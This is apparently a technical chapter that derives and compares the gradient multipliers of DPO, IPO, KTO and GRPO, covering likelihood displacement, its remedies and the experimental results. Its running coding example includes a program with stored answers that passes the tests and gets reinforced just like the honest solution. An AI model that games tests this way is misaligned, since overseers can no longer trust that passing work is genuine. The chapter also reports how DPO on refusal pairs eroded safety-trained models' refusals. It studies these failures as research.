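$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the reference model reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and $Z(x)$ is its normalising constant. Only the last term depends on $\pi$. A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. As *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes, this solution assumes a search over all possible policies. A network that can't represent $\pi^*$ learns a different policy, as Dymetman's small model did.

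Since $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that the judge prefers $y_w$ (the winner) to $y_l$ (the loser) depends only on how far $\pi^*$ departs from the reference model on each. DPO puts the model in training in place of $\pi^*$ and looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. Its loss is the negative log of that probability, averaged over the dataset:

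$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(m)\big],\qquad m=\beta h_\theta(x,y_w)-\beta h_\theta(x,y_l)$$

The margin $m$ is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward that fits the Bradley-Terry model equals some policy's implicit reward plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, so implicit rewards are general enough to define the margin.

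### The weight on a pair

The derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$, and the frozen reference model contributes no gradient. A descent step on one pair is therefore

$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The preferred response gets the multiplier $+\beta\sigma(-m)$ and the rejected one gets $-\beta\sigma(-m)$.

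At the start of training the model equals its reference, so every log-ratio and every margin is zero. With $\beta=0.1$, every pair then has a weight of 0.05. The weight falls to about 0.012 for a pair that the model orders correctly by a margin of 2, and rises to about 0.088 for one that it orders wrongly by 2. As the margin in the wrong direction grows, the weight approaches $\beta$ but never exceeds it.

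At this $\beta$, a margin of 2 requires a difference of 20 between the two log-ratios. In a pair of 200-token responses, it is enough for each token of the preferred response to become 5% more probable and each token of the rejected one 5% less probable.

When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, every pair counted equally however well the model already ordered it, and the language model could degenerate. With the weight, DPO did at least as well as PPO-based training at sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

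### Pairs on the coding prompt

In the four-response toy model, subtracting the rejected response's score function from the preferred one's gives +1 for the preferred response's logit, −1 for the rejected one's and 0 for the other two. The starting weight is 0.05, so a learning rate of 20 makes the first step change each of the two affected logits by 1 in size, which keeps the steps comparable with the earlier ones.

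Suppose a batch contains the pairs "A over C" and "B over D". An update averaged over the two pairs raises the probabilities of A and B from 0.25 to 0.37 and lowers those of C and D to 0.13. The honest median function and the program with stored answers gain equally, as they did under the verifier's rewards, because each was preferred to a failing program.

Now suppose the judge compares A and B directly and picks B, an outcome to which the reward-model scores give a 73% probability. A's multiplier is negative because B won the comparison, so one step on "B over A" raises B's probability to 0.53 and cuts A's to 0.07. C and D end at 0.20 each, which leaves A, the only correct program, less likely than either of the broken ones. No baseline could have produced this from the reward-model scores, since A's score of 2.0 is above the group average of 1.5 and earns a positive advantage.

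A preference pair records only the order of its two responses. The score gaps in "A over C", "B over A" and "C over D" are 1.5, 1.0 and 0, but all three pairs start with the same weight of 0.05. A step on "C over D" raises C to 0.53 and lowers A and B to 0.20. This reinforces C, a program that fails its tests, because the pair ranks it above an equally bad one.

The size of a preference can still enter through repetition. If judges pick $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability $p$, the two possible labels pull in opposite directions, and the expected multiplier on $y_1$ is

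$$\beta\big[p\,\sigma(-m)-(1-p)\,\sigma(m)\big]=\beta\big[p-\sigma(m)\big]$$

where $m$ is now the margin of $y_1$ over $y_2$. At the start this is 0.032 for A against C, 0.023 for B against A and zero for C against D. The push stops when $\sigma(m)=p$, which for A against C happens at a margin of 1.5, the true gap. But this takes many judgements of the same pair, or of pairs similar enough for the model to generalise between them.

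### IPO and the bounded margin

With a single judgement per pair, $p$ is effectively 1, which $\sigma(m)$ approaches but never reaches, so DPO's loss has no minimum at any finite margin. The weight shrinks but stays positive, so enough training can drive the rejected response's probability towards zero whatever the value of $\beta$. The KL penalty in the original objective then no longer constrains the policy.

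Azar and colleagues designed IPO (identity preference optimisation) to prevent this. It replaces the logistic loss with a squared distance from a fixed target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\Big(h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

For $\beta=0.1$ the target is a log-ratio difference of 5, or a margin of 0.5 on DPO's scale. Below the target, IPO pushes the two responses apart with a force proportional to the remaining distance. Above it, the multipliers change sign and pull the responses back together. The table gives the multiplier on the preferred response as a multiple of its starting value:

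| Margin on DPO's scale | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.76 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.24 | −3 |

If judges pick A over C 82% of the time, the log-ratio difference settles at 3.2 under IPO and 15 under DPO. If they always pick A, it settles at 5 under IPO but keeps growing without limit under DPO.

The squared loss is also easier to analyse. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) contrasts IPO's optimal policy, which has a closed form, with DPO's, which is unique but in general only the implicit solution of an equation. (When the judges' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, DPO's solution is the familiar $\pi^*$.)

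IPO's bound applies only to the difference between two log-ratios. This difference can be 5 when the preferred response has become more likely, or when both responses have become less likely.

### Likelihood displacement

In the toy model, a step on one pair always makes the preferred response more likely. A small step of size $w$ on "A over C" changes the log-probability of A by $w(1-\pi_A+\pi_C)$, which is positive. Real networks behave differently because responses share parameters, and researchers have repeatedly found that preferred responses lose probability during DPO training.

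Training can lower the loss, and so widen the margin, while the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named this likelihood displacement. The lost probability has to go to other responses. The paper calls displacement benign if those are as good as the preferred response, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

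Their simplest experiment used prompts that ask the model to agree or disagree with a statement in one token. They first fine-tuned three models, of 1, 2 and 8 billion parameters, on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single prompt. In every run, the preferred token's probability fell by at least 0.21 at some point in training. For the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model and the pair "No over Never", the probability of No fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01 on average, and variants of Yes were among the tokens that gained most. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and "Yes over No", the probability of Yes fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to other spellings of yes, which is harmless.

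Using one prompt and one-token answers rules out long responses and conflicts between training examples as causes. Razin and colleagues trace the effect to the geometry of the network's output layer. A language model computes each token's logit as the inner product of a hidden vector, which summarises the text so far, and the token's own vector. DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's, which raises the logit of every token whose vector points that way.

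A one-dimensional example shows how training a model to prefer No over Never can make Yes more likely. Suppose the tokens Yes, No and Never are represented by the numbers +1, −1 and −1.5, and each starts with probability 1/3. The difference between No and Never is +0.5, so a unit step adds 0.5 to the hidden value. This raises the logit of Yes by 0.5 and lowers those of No and Never by 0.5 and 0.75. No has become more likely relative to Never, as the loss requires, but its probability has dropped to 0.22 while that of Yes has risen to 0.60. The full analysis also lets the token vectors move, which directly raises the preferred token's logit. Displacement still occurs when the two tokens' vectors overlap enough to outweigh that effect.

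For longer responses the hidden vectors matter too. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the hidden vectors over the tokens of the two responses. The authors' similarity measure, the CHES score (centred hidden embedding similarity), is

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

A higher CHES score should mean more displacement. To test this, the pairs in two public preference datasets were ranked by score, and DPO was run on subsets of 512 pairs from five points in each ranking. On the UltraFeedback dataset, subsets with higher scores showed more severe displacement in all the models, and in the lowest-scoring subsets the preferred responses gained probability. Edit distance, a measure of how much the wording differs, did not predict displacement. These results are better evidence for the prediction than its derivation, which treats hidden vectors as free parameters, although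 they aren't in a real network.

Displacement did the most damage in a test of safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, sampled two answers per request from each, and labelled refusals as preferred over compliance. When both answers were of the same kind, a reward model chose the preferred one. For over 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so most of the training pairs ranked one refusal above another. After DPO, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The objective had no term for helpfulness that could have traded off against refusing.

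This is the "C over D" problem in a network with shared parameters. The pair marks one refusal as bad without recording that both are refusals, so lowering the probability of one can also lower the probability of the other. It is less clear how often displacement does harm elsewhere. DPO has improved general instruction following in many projects, and the paper infers from this that displacement is often benign there.

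### Remedies for displacement

IPO does not fix this problem. Razin and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their one-token and CHES experiments with it, as expected, because IPO bounds only the difference.

Filtering the training pairs worked better. When DPO was trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, it raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but when more pairs were kept, refusal rates fell again. The filter mostly removed pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers. Its drawback is that it discards at least 85% of the data, although training on a separate set of human-labelled responses avoided displacement without filtering.

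Another option is to add a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss. The multiplier on the preferred response then becomes $\beta\sigma(-m)+\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a constant, and the multiplier on the rejected response remains $-\beta\sigma(-m)$. The constant keeps pushing up the preferred response's probability after the weight on the pair has fallen close to zero. Adding the term also prevented the drop in refusals, but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did.

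Tuan and Wang (2024), in *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples*, explain why DPO needs such a term. The weight DPO gives a pair goes to zero as the rejected response's probability does, even if the preferred response is still unlikely, so a model can minimise the loss on that pair solely by making the rejected response less likely. They also calculate that when both responses contain the same token, DPO tends to lower that token's probability in both once the preferred response is more likely than the rejected one.

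Tuan and Wang prefer to pair DPO with a loss called ExMATE, which penalises the probability of the bad example instead of its log-probability. The good example's multiplier stays at 1, while the bad one's is proportional to its length-normalised probability, so it shrinks as that response becomes less likely. In their experiments, adding ExMATE to DPO gave an 18% higher win rate than adding supervised fine-tuning.

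Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, also propose weakening the push on the rejected response. The multipliers on the two score functions are equal and opposite, but the derivatives of the loss with respect to the two responses' probabilities, $p_w$ and $p_l$, are not:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial p_w}=-\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{p_w},\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial p_l}=+\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{p_l}$$

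If the preferred response has probability 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, the loss is four times as sensitive to the rejected one's probability, and the ratio grows as training succeeds. The Balanced-DPO paper calls this gradient imbalance. Its method reweights the gradient to even out the two derivatives, and the paper reports that this helped on several benchmarks. Exact balance requires multipliers proportional to each response's own probability, so the preferred response in this example would get a multiplier four times as large as the rejected one's. The drawback is that a good response the model rarely produces would get a very small multiplier.

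Ma and colleagues call imbalance the root cause of DPO's limitations, including a tendency to overrate responses outside the training data. Their formulas show one way this can happen. When a high-probability response loses a comparison, the probability it gives up spreads over all the other responses. Suppose C has probability 0.7 and the other three responses have 0.1 each. A unit step on "A over C" lowers C to 0.35 and raises A to 0.37, but it also raises B from 0.10 to 0.14, although B appears in no pair.

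Imbalance can't explain the one-token experiments, however. Like the toy model, the analysis assumes that the gradients of different responses' logits are nearly orthogonal. Under that assumption, training on a single pair always raises the preferred response's probability. Razin and colleagues saw the preferred token's probability collapse when they trained on a single pair, so overlap between responses must be part of the cause.

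### GRPO as an average over pairs

With rewards of 0 or 1, GRPO's update is also a difference between good and bad responses. Take a group of $K$ responses with $m$ successes and $n$ failures, where $m$ now stands for a count. The mean reward is $m/K$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{mn}/K$. Each success therefore has the advantage $\sqrt{n/m}$ and each failure $-\sqrt{m/n}$. Write $s_i$ for the score function of response $i$, and $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ for the mean score functions of the successes and the failures. The update is

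$$\frac1K\Big[\sqrt{\tfrac nm}\,m\,\bar s_+-\sqrt{\tfrac mn}\,n\,\bar s_-\Big]=\frac{\sqrt{mn}}{K}\,\big(\bar s_+-\bar s_-\big)$$

The difference of the means equals the average of $s_i-s_j$ over all $mn$ pairs of a success $i$ and a failure $j$. Each $s_i-s_j$ is the direction of the DPO update for the pair "$i$ over $j$". For a group of eight responses, the factor multiplying this average is 0.5 with four successes, 0.33 with one or seven, and zero when all the responses have the same reward.

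On the median prompt, GRPO with a verifier averages over the four pairs "A over C", "A over D", "B over C" and "B over D". It never uses "B over A", because A and B have equal rewards. A DPO dataset built by a judge may well contain that pair.

*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (Truong, Pandey et al., 2026) proves this result and concludes that GRPO implicitly performs pairwise preference learning. *It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma et al., 2025) attributes GRPO's effectiveness to this pairwise contrast rather than to how accurately a large group estimates the advantage. In a group of two with one success and one failure, the update is a single preference pair with a weight of 0.5.

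The pairwise form is not peculiar to GRPO. Dr. GRPO, which skips the division by the standard deviation, has the factor $mn/K^2$, and RLOO has $mn/(K(K-1))$. Subtracting a group mean from graded rewards also gives a sum over pairs:

$$\frac1K\sum_i(r_i-\bar r)\,s_i=\frac1{K^2}\sum_{i<j}(r_i-r_j)(s_i-s_j)$$

Here each pair's weight is its reward gap. With the reward-model scores, "B over C" has a weight of 2.5, "A over C" 1.5, "B over A" 1.0, and C against D zero. A group-based advantage keeps the size of the difference, which is lost in a preference pair.

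### Displacement in GRPO

If GRPO moves along differences between responses, it should suffer from displacement too. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (December 2025), Deng, Li and colleagues found a related effect in models that learn to answer questions with a search engine. The probability of correct responses stagnates or falls even though the update is supposed to raise it, an effect they call lazy likelihood displacement.

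In the training run they describe, the likelihood of correct responses first stayed flat while rewards rose. Between about steps 60 and 120 it declined slowly while rewards kept rising, so monitoring the reward alone would not have revealed the problem. After step 120 the likelihood dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and the run collapsed.

One experiment isolated the effect of a single update using questions with both correct and incorrect sampled answers. It applied one GRPO step for each question from the same starting parameters, then measured the change in the correct answers' log-likelihood. For checkpoints from steps 120 to 140, the likelihood fell on more than half of the questions.

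In their theory, the decline comes from incorrect responses that have low probability under the model and hidden vectors similar to those of correct responses. Searching makes both conditions common. By step 140, about 60% of incorrect responses began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a correct response's search, so GRPO was penalising a good first step. The model also doesn't write the search results, and conditioning on them lowers the probability of what it writes next. Lower probabilities strengthen the effect of incorrect responses, which lowers the probabilities further.

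The remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty only when the likelihood of one of the model's actions (a search query or an answer) has dropped, and applies it only to the tokens that caused the drop. Across seven question-answering benchmarks, it achieved relative improvements over plain GRPO of 45.2% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 37.1% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Plain GRPO tends to collapse in this setting, so much of that gain may come from avoiding the collapse.

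### Where GRPO and DPO part

The equivalence between GRPO and DPO is narrower than the subtitle of *It Takes Two*, "your GRPO is secretly DPO", suggests. Truong and colleagues prove it for 0/1 rewards, without clipping, and with each response treated as a whole. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives a version with clipping, but has to treat successes and failures differently. DeepSeek's original GRPO also divides each response's term by the response's length, and *SPS* (2026) keeps this factor in its pairwise formula. With this factor, the score functions of a short success and a long failure no longer get equal and opposite weights.

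Even within those limits, the theorem concerns individual pairs. Different positive weights on the same pairs can produce different overall directions, so the theorem doesn't establish Truong and colleagues' claim that the methods share an optimisation direction and differ only in positive weights. GRPO's weight depends on how many responses in the group succeeded, while DPO's depends on how far the model has moved from its reference on that pair.

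For the median prompt, suppose the reference model assigns 0.08 to A, 0.61 to B and 0.15 each to C and D, and the model in training now assigns them 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. With $\beta=1$, the pairs in which A wins have a margin of 2 and a DPO weight of 0.12, while the pairs in which B wins have a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5. A DPO step on the average of the four pairs raises B to 0.46 and lowers A to 0.38. A GRPO step on the same four responses, without a KL penalty, raises both to 0.43. DPO gives A's pairs less weight because A has already gained a lot relative to the reference, so the step favours B, the program with stored answers.

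de Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026), in *Follow the Winners*, derive both methods from one probabilistic framework and find a further difference. GRPO is risk-neutral, meaning that it values an uncertain outcome at its average reward. DPO learns from who won a comparison, which makes it risk-seeking to a bounded degree.

The theorem also leaves out where the responses come from. GRPO draws new ones from the current model at every step, while standard DPO uses a fixed dataset. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that DPO replaces the optimisation problem altogether and gives up the exploration that makes GRPO effective on tasks with a verifier.

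Experiments by Truong and colleagues suggest that fresh responses alone don't close the gap. They trained a 7-billion-parameter agent with DPO, repeatedly pairing the best and worst of four attempts by the current model. It scored 8 to 16 percentage points below a GRPO-trained agent on all four benchmarks in the comparison, which covered question answering, general assistant tasks and competition mathematics. The weighting may not fully explain the difference, because DPO used only two of the four attempts and the ranking included small penalties for length and tool use. Their full method, which adds comparisons between individual steps and gives extra weight to pairs the model still gets wrong, beat the GRPO-trained agent on all four benchmarks.

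## Binary labels: a multiplier for each response on its own

When DPO trains on a pair of failing programs, it reinforces one of them, because the pair records only which response was preferred. A desirability label avoids this by judging each response alone. But KTO then has no second response to compare with, so it compares how far the model has moved from the reference model on each response with an estimate of how far it has moved on responses in general.

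KTO is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people value uncertain outcomes. In their model, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and each further gain or loss matters less than the one before. Ethayarajh and colleagues kept both properties but replaced the original power function with the logistic function $\sigma$, which is numerically more stable. They acknowledge that people almost certainly judge text differently from the monetary gambles used to fit the original curve. The case for KTO therefore depends on how its multiplier behaves and on experiments.

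### KTO's loss and multiplier

Let $z_0$ be the reference point and $u=\beta\,(h_\theta(x,y)-z_0)$ the scaled distance between a response's implicit reward and that point. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y-v(x,y)\big],\qquad v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma(u)&\text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(-u)&\text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

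The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much each kind of label counts, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever of them applies. (Its only job outside $v$ is to keep the loss from going negative.) The derivative of $\sigma(u)$ is $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$, and KTO treats $z_0$ as a constant, so $u$ depends on the parameters only through $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. A descent step therefore has the multiplier

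$$w(x,y)=\begin{cases}+\lambda_D\,\beta\,\sigma(u)\,(1-\sigma(u))&\text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\ -\lambda_U\,\beta\,\sigma(u)\,(1-\sigma(u))&\text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

A high enough baseline turns a positive advantage into a negative one, but changing $z_0$ only makes KTO's multiplier larger or smaller.

### The reference point

In theory, $z_0$ is the KL divergence from the reference model, which is the average implicit reward of the model's own responses. Suppose $\beta=0.1$, $\lambda_D=1$, and training has raised the log-probability of a good response by 20. If $z_0$ is still zero, $u$ is 2 and the multiplier has fallen from 0.025 to 0.010. If $z_0$ has also risen to 20, $u$ is zero and the multiplier returns to 0.025. Further gains for a good response thus shrink the multiplier only once that response has gained more than the model's typical output. Ethayarajh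 and colleagues argue that this forces the model to learn exactly what makes the response good, since an indiscriminate increase also raises the KL divergence and does not reduce the loss.

Measuring the divergence properly would require sampling from the model throughout training, which is slow. KTO instead takes a microbatch of $m$ examples, matches each prompt with the next example's response (and the last prompt with the first response), and averages the log-ratios:

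$$\hat z_0=\max\Big(0,\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}\Big)$$

The mismatch is deliberate because datasets often contain responses that someone picked as clear examples of good or bad answers, and their implicit rewards tend to be unusually large in magnitude. The estimate is biased, as the paper acknowledges, and computing it requires an extra forward pass. If supervised fine-tuning on the same desirable responses came first, the estimate soon approaches zero, and a developer can fix it at zero instead.

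No gradient flows through $\hat z_0$. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that this makes training more stable and that the reference point exists only to control saturation. The loss on an undesirable response falls when $u$ falls, which happens when the response becomes less likely or when $z_0$ rises. With a gradient through $z_0$, training could lower this loss by moving the model away from the reference model on everything else.

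The reference point can also be estimated in other ways. In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) applied KTO to a diffusion language model, for which estimating even one response's log-probability takes a lot of computation. They used the mean implicit reward of the training batch as the reference point, again without a gradient. This takes no extra computation, and they prove that it minimises the variance in the centred scores from estimation noise, among all reference points shared by the whole batch.

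### Labels on the coding prompt

Suppose a grader runs the tests and labels A and B desirable and C and D undesirable. The genuine median function and the program with stored answers therefore get the same label. At the start of training, every implicit reward is zero and so is $z_0$, so $u=0$ and $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))=0.25$. With $\beta=0.1$ and both $\lambda$s equal to 1, A and B get a multiplier of +0.025 and C and D get −0.025. With a learning rate of 40, chosen to keep the steps comparable, an update averaged over the four responses raises the probabilities of A and B to 0.31 each and lowers those of C and D to 0.19 each. GRPO makes exactly the same step from the verifier's rewards.

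Labels help when both responses are bad. A step on C and D, both labelled undesirable, lowers them to 0.19 each and raises A and B to 0.31 each, whereas DPO's step on "C over D" raised C to 0.53. Labels preserve the absolute judgement of each response, which the Bradley-Terry model discards. In a related result, Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that adding a constant to every reward on a prompt, which cancels in a comparison, changes the values KTO assigns as long as the reference point stays fixed.

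This benefit disappears if the labels come from splitting preference pairs. "B over A" then becomes a desirable label for B and an undesirable label for A, even though A is the only correct program. The multipliers are +0.025 for B and −0.025 for A, so KTO's first step has the same direction as DPO's with half the weight. Since Ethayarajh and colleagues made most of their labels this way, their comparisons with DPO mainly test how the multipliers change later in training.

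### When the model disagrees with the label

With $\lambda=1$, the size of KTO's multiplier is $\beta\,\sigma(-u)\,\sigma(u)$, while DPO's weight on a pair is $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. The formulas differ by the factor $\sigma(u)$, which goes to zero when the model has moved against a desirable label. For $\beta=0.1$ the sizes are:

| Value of $u$ (desirable response) or $m$ (pair) | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
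| −4 | 0.002 | 0.098 |
| −2 | 0.010 | 0.088 |
| 0 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

In both DPO and KTO, the multiplier is close to zero once the model has learned a response. If the model has moved in the wrong direction, DPO's multiplier is near its maximum, while KTO's is again close to zero. KTO's multiplier for an undesirable response also vanishes if the response has become either much less or much more likely.

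Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that an example's contribution to the gradient goes to zero at both extremes of the log-ratio, provided that its score function stays bounded. They think this may protect against noise, because a response labelled desirable may be mislabelled if it keeps losing probability while the model learns from the rest of the data. But a correctly labelled hard example can show the same pattern, so KTO can underfit. To counter this, they suggest a smaller $\beta$ and more passes over the data. For a good response whose log-ratio is 40 below the reference point, the multiplier is 7% of its peak at $\beta=0.1$ and 96% of its peak at $\beta=0.01$.

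KTO treats an example as "hard", and ignores it, only after updates on other examples have pushed the model against its label. Since $u$ measures movement since the start of training, a good response with very low probability under the reference model still begins with the full multiplier, and so does a mislabelled one. This should filter out isolated mistakes much better than systematic ones. If graders mark every program with stored answers as desirable, the updates on those programs reinforce each other and raise $u$.

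Likelihood displacement is also possible with KTO. Each desirable response has its own term in KTO's loss, and making a bad response less likely doesn't reduce that term as it can reduce DPO's loss. But the responses still share parameters, and Ethayarajh and colleagues report that the implicit rewards of desirable and undesirable examples both fall when the learning rate is too high.

### Contradictory preferences

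Suppose a share $p>1/2$ of the judges prefer $y_a$ to $y_b$ and the rest prefer $y_b$. DPO's expected push stops when $\sigma(m)=p$, which gives the optimal policy

$$\frac{\pi(y_a\mid x)}{\pi(y_b\mid x)}=\Big(\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)^{1/\beta}\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_b\mid x)}$$

The optimal DPO policy still gives $y_b$ the higher probability, even though the majority prefers the other response, if the reference model favours $y_b$ by more than the factor $(p/(1-p))^{1/\beta}$. For a 60–40 split, this factor is 1.5 at $\beta=1$ and 58 at $\beta=0.1$. Even a factor of 58 is small for long texts, since an average difference of 2% in the probability of each token produces it between two 200-token responses.

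KTO behaves differently on the same data. Once the pairs are split, $y_a$ is labelled desirable in a share $p$ of cases and undesirable in the rest. Its expected multiplier is therefore $\lambda\beta(2p-1)\,\sigma(u_a)(1-\sigma(u_a))$, which is always positive, while that of $y_b$ is always negative. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that a KTO update makes the majority's choice relatively more likely, whatever the reference model favours. The proof requires $\lambda_D=\lambda_U$, a reference point that stays fixed during the update, and only these two possible responses to the prompt.

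The theorem compares the policy DPO ends at with the direction in which KTO moves, which makes KTO look slightly better than it should. DPO also moves towards the majority's answer, multiplying the odds of $y_a$ by 58 in the example, but it stops there because its objective penalises leaving the reference model. KTO has no such stopping point, so a 60–40 split and a 99–1 split both push the model towards always answering $y_a$, at different speeds. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness. They advise using DPO when preference data is clean and consistent, and KTO when it is noisy or contradictory.

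### KTO and DPO in experiments

KTO grew out of the offline PPO variant with rewards of +1 and −1, which had matched DPO at every size below Llama-30B. Let $q$ be a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the reference model. Ignoring the value network's baseline, the variant gives a token in a good response the multiplier $+q$ until $q$ exceeds 4, and a token in a bad response $-q$ until $q$ drops below 0.25. Beyond those limits the multiplier is zero. PPO normally clips much sooner, for example at 1.2 and 0.8. The variant's results were early evidence that a single bit per response could be enough if the multiplier shrank or stopped in the right places. KTO's smooth curve was meant to improve on the variant.

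The 2024 experiments used Pythia and Llama models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared their answers with the responses that supervised fine-tuning would have used as targets. When supervised fine-tuning came first, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without supervised fine-tuning, KTO did significantly better than DPO on the 7- and 30-billion-parameter Llama models, but there was no significant difference on the Pythia models.

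A more detailed test started from a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B and made one pass over the UltraFeedback dataset. BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Training | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one response from each pair | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| KTO, $z_0$ fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with $\log\sigma$ in place of $\sigma$ | 42.5 | 43.2 |
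| KTO without saturation | 42.0 | 6.1 |

The most informative version is the one with $\log\sigma$, which uses the same labels as KTO but weights a desirable response by $\beta\,\sigma(-u)$. This weight has DPO's shape and stays high when the model's implicit reward contradicts the label. With it, nearly all of KTO's lead over DPO vanished, so the lead seems to come mostly from the shape of the multiplier and little from using labels.

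In the last row, the value function is a straight line, so the multiplier never shrinks. Training on a fixed dataset then keeps lowering the log-probability of the bad responses without limit. The model's score on BBH collapsed, but the same model still beat DPO on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chat responses, by 10.3 to 7.8.

KTO's gains were uneven as well. Its scores on MMLU (general knowledge) and HumanEval (programming) were within a point of DPO's, but on TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering benchmark, it scored 31.2 to DPO's 36.5. KTO had a clearer lead with human graders, who made 214 comparisons for each method and preferred the KTO model's answer to the dataset's own answer 72.9% of the time, against 62.1% for DPO. KTO may perform better than these results suggest, because the tests generally used DPO's default learning rate and the paper now recommends a rate 2 to 10 times higher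 for KTO.

These models are now old, and there is less independent evidence. Jindal and colleagues trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model, with their version of KTO. An automatic judge preferred the trained model to the original 65.9% of the time on one dataset and 62.3% on another. This shows that unpaired labels work in a very different kind of language model, but it doesn't show how KTO compares with DPO. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) tested 20 variants of DPO, a family that includes KTO according to its literature review, under identical conditions. It found that rankings reversed between models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, which is a reason to distrust any general ranking.

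### Unequal numbers of good and bad labels

Real feedback rarely arrives in equal amounts. If a dataset has $n_D$ desirable and $n_U$ undesirable examples, the multipliers at the start of training add up to $\lambda_D n_D\beta/4$ on the positive side and $\lambda_U n_U\beta/4$ on the negative side. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

$$1\le\frac{\lambda_D\,n_D}{\lambda_U\,n_U}\le\frac32$$

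With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones and $\lambda_U=1$, $\lambda_D$ should be between 10 and 15. In a test of this setting, Llama-7B was trained with KTO on all the undesirable examples but only 10% of the desirable ones, with $\lambda_D=13.33$. It still outperformed a model trained with DPO on the full set of pairs. Most of the undesirable responses no longer had a preferred counterpart, so KTO's success did not depend on hidden pairing in the data.

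GRPO achieves this balance automatically. In a group with one success and ten failures, the success has an advantage of 3.16 and each failure −0.32, so the positive and negative multipliers are equal in total size. KTO has no group to average over, so the developer has to set the weights by hand. These weights apply to the whole dataset, so a prompt with only undesirable labels stays unbalanced.

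The recommended range is empirical. A ratio of 4:3 worked best on one mixture of datasets and 1:1 on UltraFeedback. On UltraFeedback, halving $\lambda_D$ cut the BBH score from 52.6 to 30.5, and doubling it lowered the score to 45.3. When Jindal and colleagues removed part of each class, they also found desirable examples more valuable than undesirable ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving the undesirable class more weight than the desirable one when avoiding bad responses matters most, as in preventing toxic output.

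Weights can also restore the strength of a judgement, which a label omits. *Reward Difference Optimization For Sample Reweighting In Offline RLHF* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) multiplies a pair's loss by the gap between the two responses' reward-model scores, raised to a power between 0 and 1. The paper applies this to DPO and also tests it with KTO.

### Training on only one sign

KTO can run on desirable examples alone. When Ethayarajh and colleagues tried this with $\beta=0.01$, the results were close to those of supervised fine-tuning. This is because a small $\beta$ keeps $u$ near zero, so every response gets almost the same positive multiplier, as it does in supervised fine-tuning.

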